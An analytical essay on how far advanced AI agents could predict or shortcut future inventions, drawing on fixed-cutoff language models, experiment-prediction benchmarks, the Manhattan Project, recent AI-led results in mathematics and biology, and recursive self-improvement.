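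The forecast that the grandmaster will win is unusually safe because her rating summarizes many earlier games. No such record exists for an agent more capable than any that has existed. The grandmaster also starts from a position she can win, and predicting success requires some reason to think the goal is feasible. No amount of skill can produce checkmate with only a king and a knight against a lone king, and no agent can build a heat engine that exceeds Carnot's efficiency limit. Methods become predictable when very few of them work, as with Hall and Héroult's aluminium process.

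A stronger player isn't necessarily good at predicting weaker ones either. In 2020 Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues measured how often chess programs picked the move an amateur had made. Stockfish, which can beat any human, matched the amateur's move roughly 40 per cent of the time or less, while Maia, which had learned from millions of amateur games, matched it about half the time. Similarly, an agent that could find the best possible aeroplane might be poor at guessing which one people will build, unless it had also studied people.

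### Models that have read only old texts

Since nobody can test an advanced agent on the inventions of the next century, researchers can instead test a present-day AI system on those of the last century by leaving them out of its training text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a language model (a program that learns to predict text) with 13 billion adjustable numbers, trained on English books, newspapers, patents, scientific journals and law reports published before 1931.

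Such a model gives every piece of text a probability P. The text's surprisal is −log₂(P), which researchers divide by its length in bytes. An ordinary letter takes one byte, so a 100-letter description with a surprisal of 1 bit per byte has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and one with 1.5 bits per byte has a probability of 2⁻¹⁵⁰. Levine and colleagues calculated the surprisal under talkie of nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* and averaged the results by decade. The average rose after 1930, especially for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

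This rise in surprise has more mundane explanations than a limit on how far ahead the model can predict. A sentence about a satellite called Sputnik is improbable partly because the name is new to the model. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), which describes a model called TypewriterLM, applies a similar measure to historical events and finds that surprise can start to rise shortly before the cutoff date as well as after it.

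*Lüshi-1840* (2026), about a model of classical Chinese, shows the difficulty more clearly. Its researchers tested models on year-by-year histories, compiled after 1840, that cover events before and after that date. For several models trained on older text, surprise was 9 to 20 per cent higher for the later years, whether or not their training texts stopped in 1840. One of these models had been trained on a collection that included the history used to test it. Four general-purpose models showed almost no change. Surprise seems to depend mostly on how much of a model's training text is about a given year.

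Surprise at a description is an even weaker test of invention, because someone who isn't surprised to hear of a helicopter may have no idea how to build one. Levine and colleagues propose the better test of whether a model of this kind can arrive at later inventions and discoveries by itself. Their examples are Igor Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation and Chester Carlson's 1942 patent on dry photocopying. They don't report any attempts. The helicopter would be the easiest to misjudge, since several inventors had got one off the ground before 1931 and the model could have read about them. Carlson mostly combined known effects of light and static electricity, so his patent would be a good test of recombination.

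The researchers tested a much smaller step. They showed models trained on old text a few example programs in Python, a modern programming language, and gave each model a hundred attempts at each new problem. The models solved a few. In the best case, talkie saw a program that encodes a message by shifting every letter five places forward, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. All the correct solutions were either single lines or small changes to the examples. This is a very short local search, though it is impressive for a model with almost no exposure to digital computers.

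The model's own forecasts are poor. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks our* quotes its prediction that steamships would connect London and New York in ten days in 2026, although fast liners already crossed the Atlantic in about five days in 1930. Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data Speaks Like the Most Old-Timey* quotes its opinion that talking pictures will never replace silent films, although Hollywood had almost completed that change by 1930. The model seems to have imitated typical old prose instead of reasoning from the latest facts. It also said in one answer that a second world war was unlikely and in another that it would come in 1936, so someone who remembered only the second answer could credit the model with foresight like that of H. G. Wells.

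Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s* reports psychologist Adam Mastroianni's remark that an AI given everything the ancient Greeks knew would call a moon landing impossible. That is probably true of a model that repeats the common opinion of its sources, as talkie often does. But another system might get beyond its sources, as Tsiolkovsky did using textbooks that never mentioned space travel.

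### Leaks, and the test of general relativity

Keeping later text out of the training data is hard because library catalogues contain wrong dates and old books come with modern introductions. Levine and colleagues built a filter for such material, but their model could still name Franklin Roosevelt as president and describe his New Deal laws, and it produced some details about the Second World War and the United Nations. Wilkowski (2026), in *Jak zbudować historyczny model językowy odporny na anachronizmy?* (How to build a historical language model that resists anachronisms), describes a model trained on documents from 1800 to 1875 that repeated the phrase "Digitized by Google" in its answers because the phrase appeared in the collection.

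Later knowledge can also enter when developers teach a model to answer questions. Talkie's makers had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade its answers, and they acknowledge that this made its behaviour somewhat modern. According to Wilkowski, TypewriterLM's developers had a Claude model write 1,000 sample answers using only words from a dictionary of period documents, then checked them all by hand. Such leaks hardly matter if a model still can't invent the photocopier, but they make a success hard to interpret, because even one leaked fact might explain it.

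Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model with a knowledge cutoff of 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and his idea that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. Hermann Minkowski had joined space and time into a single geometry, and mathematicians had developed the equations for curved spaces. This earlier work makes the test easier than it sounds, though the few remaining steps are very difficult.

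The judges would also need to limit the number of attempts. A model that proposed a million theories, one of them Einstein's, would have discovered nothing unless it could also identify the right one. General relativity is also a law rather than a technology. A reader of Einstein's 1915 papers would have had no reason to expect satellites carrying clocks, even though satellite navigation has to correct for relativity because clocks in orbit gain about 38 microseconds a day.

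Michael Hla came closest to actually attempting this with GPT-1900, a model with about 3.3 billion parameters. He gave it descriptions of experiments that had puzzled physicists around 1900. Its replies sometimes included the idea that light comes in definite amounts of energy, or that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, but Hla thought it was too small to reason properly. According to the notes for one version, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard version's training data included some material from after 1900. The notes also list a final stage of training by reward, called discovery RL. Rewards set by someone who knows modern physics can steer a model towards the right words. A companion model, *GPT-1905*, has a cutoff just before special relativity, so it starts with Lorentz's theory of electrons and is much closer to the target.

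Other models with fixed cutoffs could support similar tests. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists Ranke-4B, a family with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, and ChronoGPT, which has a separate version for each year from 1999 to 2024. Researchers could use such a series to test whether models produce the idea for an invention more easily as their cutoffs get closer to its date. All of these models are small. Levine and colleagues planned to release a fixed-cutoff model in the summer of 2026 that would be about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), but it does not seem to have appeared by early October.

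### Predicting the results of experiments

Up-to-date models can be tested differently, by having them predict the results of experiments they can't have read about. In 2024 Xiaoliang Luo, Bradley Love and colleagues published BrainBench, which uses 200 summaries of neuroscience papers from 2023. Each summary has a second version with altered results, and the task is to pick the original. A language model's choice was the version whose text it predicted better. The models were right 81 per cent of the time on average, compared with 63 per cent for the 171 human experts.

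The same year, Luke Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 predict the effects in 70 survey experiments on Americans. Its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real effects, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.90 for studies that were unpublished when the model was trained, so memorization can't explain the result. But survey experiments measure how ordinary people respond to a few sentences of text, and a language model's training data includes a great deal about that subject.

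In 2025, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested a task closer to invention, predicting which of two ideas for improving AI systems would do better in tests. Their system, a version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier comparisons and able to search for papers, was right 77 per cent of the time. On questions about language processing it scored 64 per cent, while human experts scored 49 per cent, no better than chance. OpenAI's o3, without the special training, also did no better than chance. On unpublished ideas, the trained system scored 64 per cent. Its skill evidently came from thousands of past results in the same field, which a forecaster of an entirely new technology wouldn't have.

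A test like this can still measure recognition instead of judgement. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model with 20 billion parameters was given pairs of competing theories from five episodes and asked which theory reinterpreted the evidence. Three episodes were historical, including Einstein's relativity against Lorentz's aether, and two were invented. With the original names, the model was right in 87 per cent of 60 trials. With every name replaced, it scored 48 per cent, no better than guessing. Relativity was the exception, at 100 per cent throughout, because the model could recognise the formula whatever its symbols were called. Hassabis's test could have the same problem. The model also did well on the invented episodes until the names were replaced, so meaningful names must help in some way besides reminding the model of the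 history.

All these tests supply the candidates and require only a choice between them. An inventor usually has far more than two options. Suppose a model judges about a million designs (2²⁰) in pairs, in a knockout tournament. The best design has to win twenty rounds to be chosen. If the model is right 81 per cent of the time, as on BrainBench, and its errors are independent, the best design has about a 1.5 per cent chance (0.81²⁰) of being chosen. With 99 per cent accuracy, the chance would be 82 per cent, but the result would be useful only if the million designs included a good one.

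## How much an advanced agent could shortcut

An agent that can't judge which of a million designs is best can still build and test some of them. An agent shortcuts an invention if it reaches it with fewer steps, experiments or years than people would need. How far an advanced agent could do this depends on what takes up the time between setting a goal and having a working machine.

### From a known goal to a working machine

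When the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico opened in the spring of 1943, its physicists knew that they wanted an atomic bomb and roughly how one would work, but they still needed more than two years to build one.

Some of the delay came from missing measurements. The simplest bomb fires one piece of nuclear material into another, like a shell down a gun barrel, and Los Alamos planned to do this with plutonium. In 1944 Emilio Segrè's group measured the first samples from a reactor and found that one form, plutonium-240, split spontaneously so often that the bomb would have blown itself apart before the pieces came fully together. Glenn Seaborg, one of plutonium's discoverers, had warned of this a year earlier, but nobody could calculate how bad it would be. The laboratory switched to implosion, a much harder design in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium. Developing it took a long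 series of test explosions, many of which had to wait for the results of earlier ones.

Other delays were industrial. Engineers needed enormous electromagnets to separate uranium-235, and because copper was scarce, they wound them with more than 13,000 tonnes of silver borrowed from the US Treasury. More than 80 per cent of the project's money went to the Oak Ridge and Hanford plants, which produced the uranium-235 and plutonium, while about 4 per cent went to Los Alamos.

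Better reasoning would eliminate nearly all the time people spent thinking, but it would have less effect on the rest of the work. For example, an ordinary computer could now do almost instantly the implosion calculations that took teams weeks with punched-card machines.

| Obstacle | In the bomb project | Effect of better reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Missing measurements | How often plutonium-240 splits | Removes those that theory can replace |
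| Serial experiments | Implosion tests | Reduces their number, but not the time each takes |
| Tools to make tools | Magnets for separating uranium | Reduces the number of stages |
| Materials | Uranium ore, copper | Leaves the supply alone, but may find substitutes |
| Production | Oak Ridge and Hanford | Reduces it through better plants, which someone must still build |
| Permission | Little delay in wartime | Mostly leaves it alone |

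### What faster thinking is worth

The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as the other parts allow. Suppose a fraction e of a project is experiment time, better guesses cut the experiments by a factor c, and everything else runs s times faster. The whole project then runs faster by a factor of

1 / (e/c + (1 − e)/s).

Suppose a ten-year project includes three years of experiments. If an agent did the other seven years of work 100 times faster, that work would take 26 days, but the experiments would still take three years, so the whole project would be only about 3.3 times faster. A 1,000-fold speedup would save just another 23 days. If better guesses cut the experiment time to a fifth, on top of the 100-fold speedup, the project would take eight months, which is about 15 times faster.

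| Experiments' share of the time | Same experiments | A fifth as many | A twentieth as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 times faster | 34 times | 71 times |
| 30% | 3.3 times | 15 times | 45 times |
| 70% | 1.4 times | 7 times | 26 times |

So once thinking is fast, the dispute about shortcuts is largely about how many experiments an agent could avoid.

An agent could avoid some experiments by making each round of tests more informative. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 compounds kills a certain bacterium. Testing them one at a time takes about 512 tests on average. A chemist could instead number the compounds in binary, with ten digits each, and make ten mixtures. The first contains every compound whose first digit is 1, the second every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. She tests all ten at once, and the mixtures that kill the bacterium show which digits of the right compound's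 number are 1. This works only if the compounds don't interfere with one another. It still takes one round of testing, so if the bacteria need a week to grow, she has to wait a week.

An agent could also choose a design that needs less testing. The physicists at Los Alamos were so confident in the gun design for uranium-235 that they didn't test a complete bomb of that type before the attack on Hiroshima. They insisted on a full test of the implosion design. But even the uranium bomb relied on years of laboratory measurements.

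### Positions on the size of the shortcut

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, wrote a 2008 essay against "thinkism", his term for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems like ageing. He accepted that a superhuman AI would speed up science, but argued that nobody can learn how bodies age without observing them, and that a smarter observer doesn't make a cell's metabolism run faster. The history of atomic energy supports him, since no amount of thought in 1937 could have replaced the measurements showing that uranium splits. Kelly gives good reasons why some experiments are unavoidable, but we can't work out from them how many an advanced agent would need.

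Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect that number to be small. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superhuman AI would learn far more from each observation than people do. They also argue that living cells, which copy themselves from simple ingredients, prove that much better machines than ours are feasible. AlphaFold is probably the best evidence for their view. Finding a protein's structure in a laboratory could take months or years, and AlphaFold now predicts many structures in minutes. An agent would also need only one design that works, so it could prefer designs whose behaviour it can calculate, as Los Alamos could with the uranium gun.

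However, AlphaFold depended on decades of laboratory measurements. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that an advanced agent would have these measurements and everything else people have published. The disagreement is then about how many inventions could be worked out from existing measurements, and nobody has a good way to estimate that.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, took a position between these in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He listed what would hold back even very capable AI systems: the slow pace of the physical world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. He still expected biology to make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years, partly because he thought a very capable agent would gradually find ways around the obstacles, for example by inventing better instruments.

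One of his examples is drug trials, which he thinks are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect, so a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many. Covid vaccines worked very well, and regulators authorised them in less than a year. But they also support Kelly's view. Moderna designed its vaccine in two days in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it that December. Moderna spent much of the time in between waiting for enough of the trial's 30,000 volunteers to catch the virus. Designing the vaccine instantly would have saved less than 1 per cent of the time.

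In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could plausibly drive a century of technological progress in a decade. They estimate that the research effort AI systems can supply is growing about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4 per cent. If experiments take 30 per cent of the time and the rest runs 100 times faster, a tenfold speed-up requires cutting the time spent on experiments by a factor of about 3.2. If they take 70 per cent, the factor is about 7.2. Neither reduction seems far-fetched for a single project, but it is less clear that an agent could achieve it in most fields at once, especially those that need large new machines.

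*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, separates the invention of a method from its spread through society, which depends on how fast people and organisations change. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electricity because their owners had to reorganise their buildings and work to suit the new motors. If a ten-year project needs another twenty years to spread, shortening the project to eight months only reduces the total from thirty years to about twenty-one. The argument is strong for widespread use but weaker for when a capability first exists. An agent with its own factory would also have fewer people to persuade.

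Energy Daily repeats a *Financial Times* report that the drug company Novo Nordisk used Anthropic's AI to cut the writing of clinical study documents from more than ten weeks to ten minutes. Ten weeks is less than 3 per cent of a seven-year programme of trials. According to the same article, Anthropic's Kauderer-Abrams said the model is designed to cut clinical trials from three years to one month. A trial that has to show whether patients live longer can't finish in a month, so his claim is believable only if he meant the paperwork.

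### Mathematics, which needs no laboratory

If experiments are the main obstacle, AI systems should advance fastest in mathematics, which needs no experiments. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and most results came from a fixed procedure that averaged about three hours of computing on OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro service. OpenAI presents many of the results as solutions to, or progress on, open problems. If most of these results hold up, the shortcut in mathematics is very large.

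Checking them is slower. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* adds that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two, and that the company revised 14 more. By late November, about 42 per cent of the main results also had a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but worries about the proofs without a Lean version.

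If a model takes three hours to write a proof and a specialist takes sixty hours to check it, making the model infinitely fast would speed up the whole process by only 5 per cent. Lean can remove most of the checking, but somebody still has to confirm that the computer's version proves what the paper claims. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for a viscous fluid always have well-behaved solutions. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study by Anders Hansen of Cambridge and colleagues, who found that the Lean code did not correspond to the written proof. Hansen thinks the code probably solves the problem by a different argument, and OpenAI accepts that its models may have found two proofs. The company has also claimed a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle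 physics, is mathematically sound. It has not released the 1,147-page proof, so outsiders can't check it.

It's also hard to tell how much of the work the model did alone. OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, advises treating such claims as unverified until others can use the model. Infobae reports that two mathematicians working on Navier–Stokes accused OpenAI of having access to their data and using their ideas, and that OpenAI denied this.

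Proving a theorem also wouldn't produce a technology by itself. Engineers have designed aeroplanes for more than a century without knowing whether the Navier–Stokes equations always have smooth solutions, and physicists already use Yang–Mills theory successfully. Better algorithms would help more directly, because they could let an agent calculate results it would otherwise have to measure.

### An enzyme found in 21 hours

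Two weeks before OpenAI's release, Anthropic announced a discovery in biology. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) states that the company's AI model, Claude, made the discovery with only high-level direction from scientists. About 950 copies of the model searched a database for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), the copies gathered more than 200,000 of these enzymes, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20. In viruses that infect bacteria, one copy found a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats beside the gene for one of the enzymes. The search took 21 hours. Anthropic told reporters that an expert would need weeks or months. If the expert took eight weeks, the agents were 64 times faster.

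Human scientists then did the experiments and found that cells copy the repeats into short pieces of RNA when the virus infects them. The repeats therefore probably do something, but nobody knows what. The layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Nobody has shown that the new system edits genes, and other scientists had not yet reviewed the work when Recul described it in mid-October.

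The history of CRISPR gives some idea of how much work can remain after an initial discovery. Yoshizumi Ishino's group in Osaka noticed the repeated DNA sequences in 1987. In 2005 biologists reported that the DNA between the repeats matched viral DNA, and in 2007 an experiment showed that CRISPR protects bacteria against viruses. Researchers turned it into a programmable cutting tool in 2012, and regulators approved the first medicine based on it in 2023. Finding the repeats two months sooner would have shortened those 36 years by about half of one per cent.

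Amodei's essay uses CRISPR to support the opposite conclusion, because people took some 25 years to see what a known system could do. Better reasoning would surely have saved some of that time. Francisco Mojica, who found that CRISPR DNA matched viral DNA, spent more than a year getting journals to accept his paper. But in 1987 biologists had sequenced very few viruses, so even a perfect reasoner would have had little to match the CRISPR DNA against.

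Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, disputes how much of the new discovery was Claude's. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his group had worked on the system for four years and had shared unpublished research with Claude. He told CNN that his group's finding and Claude's are essentially the same. He doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and says he can't prove that the company used it. Anthropic has said that it did not train the model on users' conversations, and NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* finds no established evidence that Mestre's work contributed.

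Outsiders can't yet compare the two sets of evidence. If Claude's search was independent, this is another case of multiple discovery, and the agents reached in a day a result people had also found. If the group's work influenced the model or its prompt, the agents started closer to the answer than Anthropic suggests. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin made a related point about human help, noting that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists.

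A separate experiment gives a rough value for c. Anthropic had Claude design binders, proteins that stick to a chosen target molecule, and a laboratory tested them. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026) reports that at least one design worked for 14 of the 15 targets. Enterprise DNA (2026), a vendor's website, reports 354 successes among 1,320 designs, or 27 per cent, and gives 10 to 15 per cent as typical for the field. At 27 per cent, a biologist needs to test ten designs for a 95 per cent chance that at least one works. At 10 to 15 per cent, she needs to test between 19 and 29, so better guesses cut the number of tests by a factor of two or three.

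The saving in time is smaller, because laboratories test many designs together. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports success rates ranging from 90 per cent on one target to zero on another, and researchers had already studied most of the targets extensively. As with AI-designed crystals, proposing candidates was only part of the work. Adaptyv Bio, whose laboratory ran the tests, argues that AI for biology will need to learn from the physical world as well as from fixed data. The experiment supports this claim, though the company has a commercial interest in it because it sells such tests.

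### Speeding up AI research itself

An advanced agent might overcome some of these limits by first making itself better at research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out when this self-improvement would keep accelerating without more people or computers. Their analysis centres on algorithmic efficiency, A, which rises when developers need less computing to train a model of a given ability. Suppose the amount A gains each year is proportional to Aᵉ. The growth rate is that gain divided by A, so it is proportional to Aᵉ⁻¹. Each quadrupling of efficiency therefore halves the growth rate if e is 0.5 and doubles it if e is 1.5.

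Two effects contribute to e. Past improvements can make further ones easier or harder to find, and more efficient algorithms yield more capable models, which help with the research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that progress would sustain itself if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests of AI models, made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since AI coding agents arrived is 9 per cent. Over ten points, a 9 per cent gain per point compounds to a factor of 2.4, and a 15 per cent gain to 4.0.

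They think the figure has been rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon. But AI researchers also have to run experiments, training models to learn whether an idea works, and a shortage of computers, data or human judgement could weaken the feedback. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that models might improve quickly at AI research without improving as much at other work. Faster AI progress would raise s in the formula for a whole project, but further increases hardly matter once s is large. It would speed up the development of drugs or reactors much more if it also made models better at choosing which experiments to skip.

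### Leapfrogging

People already take large shortcuts when someone else has done the searching. Latecomers can skip stages that the pioneers went through, which economists call leapfrogging. Most African countries never built extensive landline networks, and their people went straight to mobile phones. These countries also weren't locked in by an old network they had to protect.

The World Bank's *World Development Report* for 1991 compared how long countries took to double their output per person once they started growing quickly. Britain took 58 years from 1780, the United States 47 years from 1839, Japan 34 years from 1885 and South Korea 11 years from 1966. The South Koreans were no more intelligent than the British, but they doubled their output per person about five times as fast. Knowledge was only part of their advantage, because they could also buy machines that already worked and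 sell to countries that were already rich.

An agent with an older civilisation's catalogue would be in a similar position to South Korea, except that nobody could sell it the machines. An agent at the frontier would lack the catalogue too.

The Soviet atomic bomb shows how much time a design alone can save. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy on 29 August 1949. The historian David Holloway estimated that spying saved one or two years. But Soviet engineers still had to find uranium, build reactors and extract the plutonium, in a country devastated by the war. Even with the design, the Soviet Union took two years and eight months to get from its first working reactor to its first nuclear explosion, about as long as the Americans, who had taken about two years and seven months.
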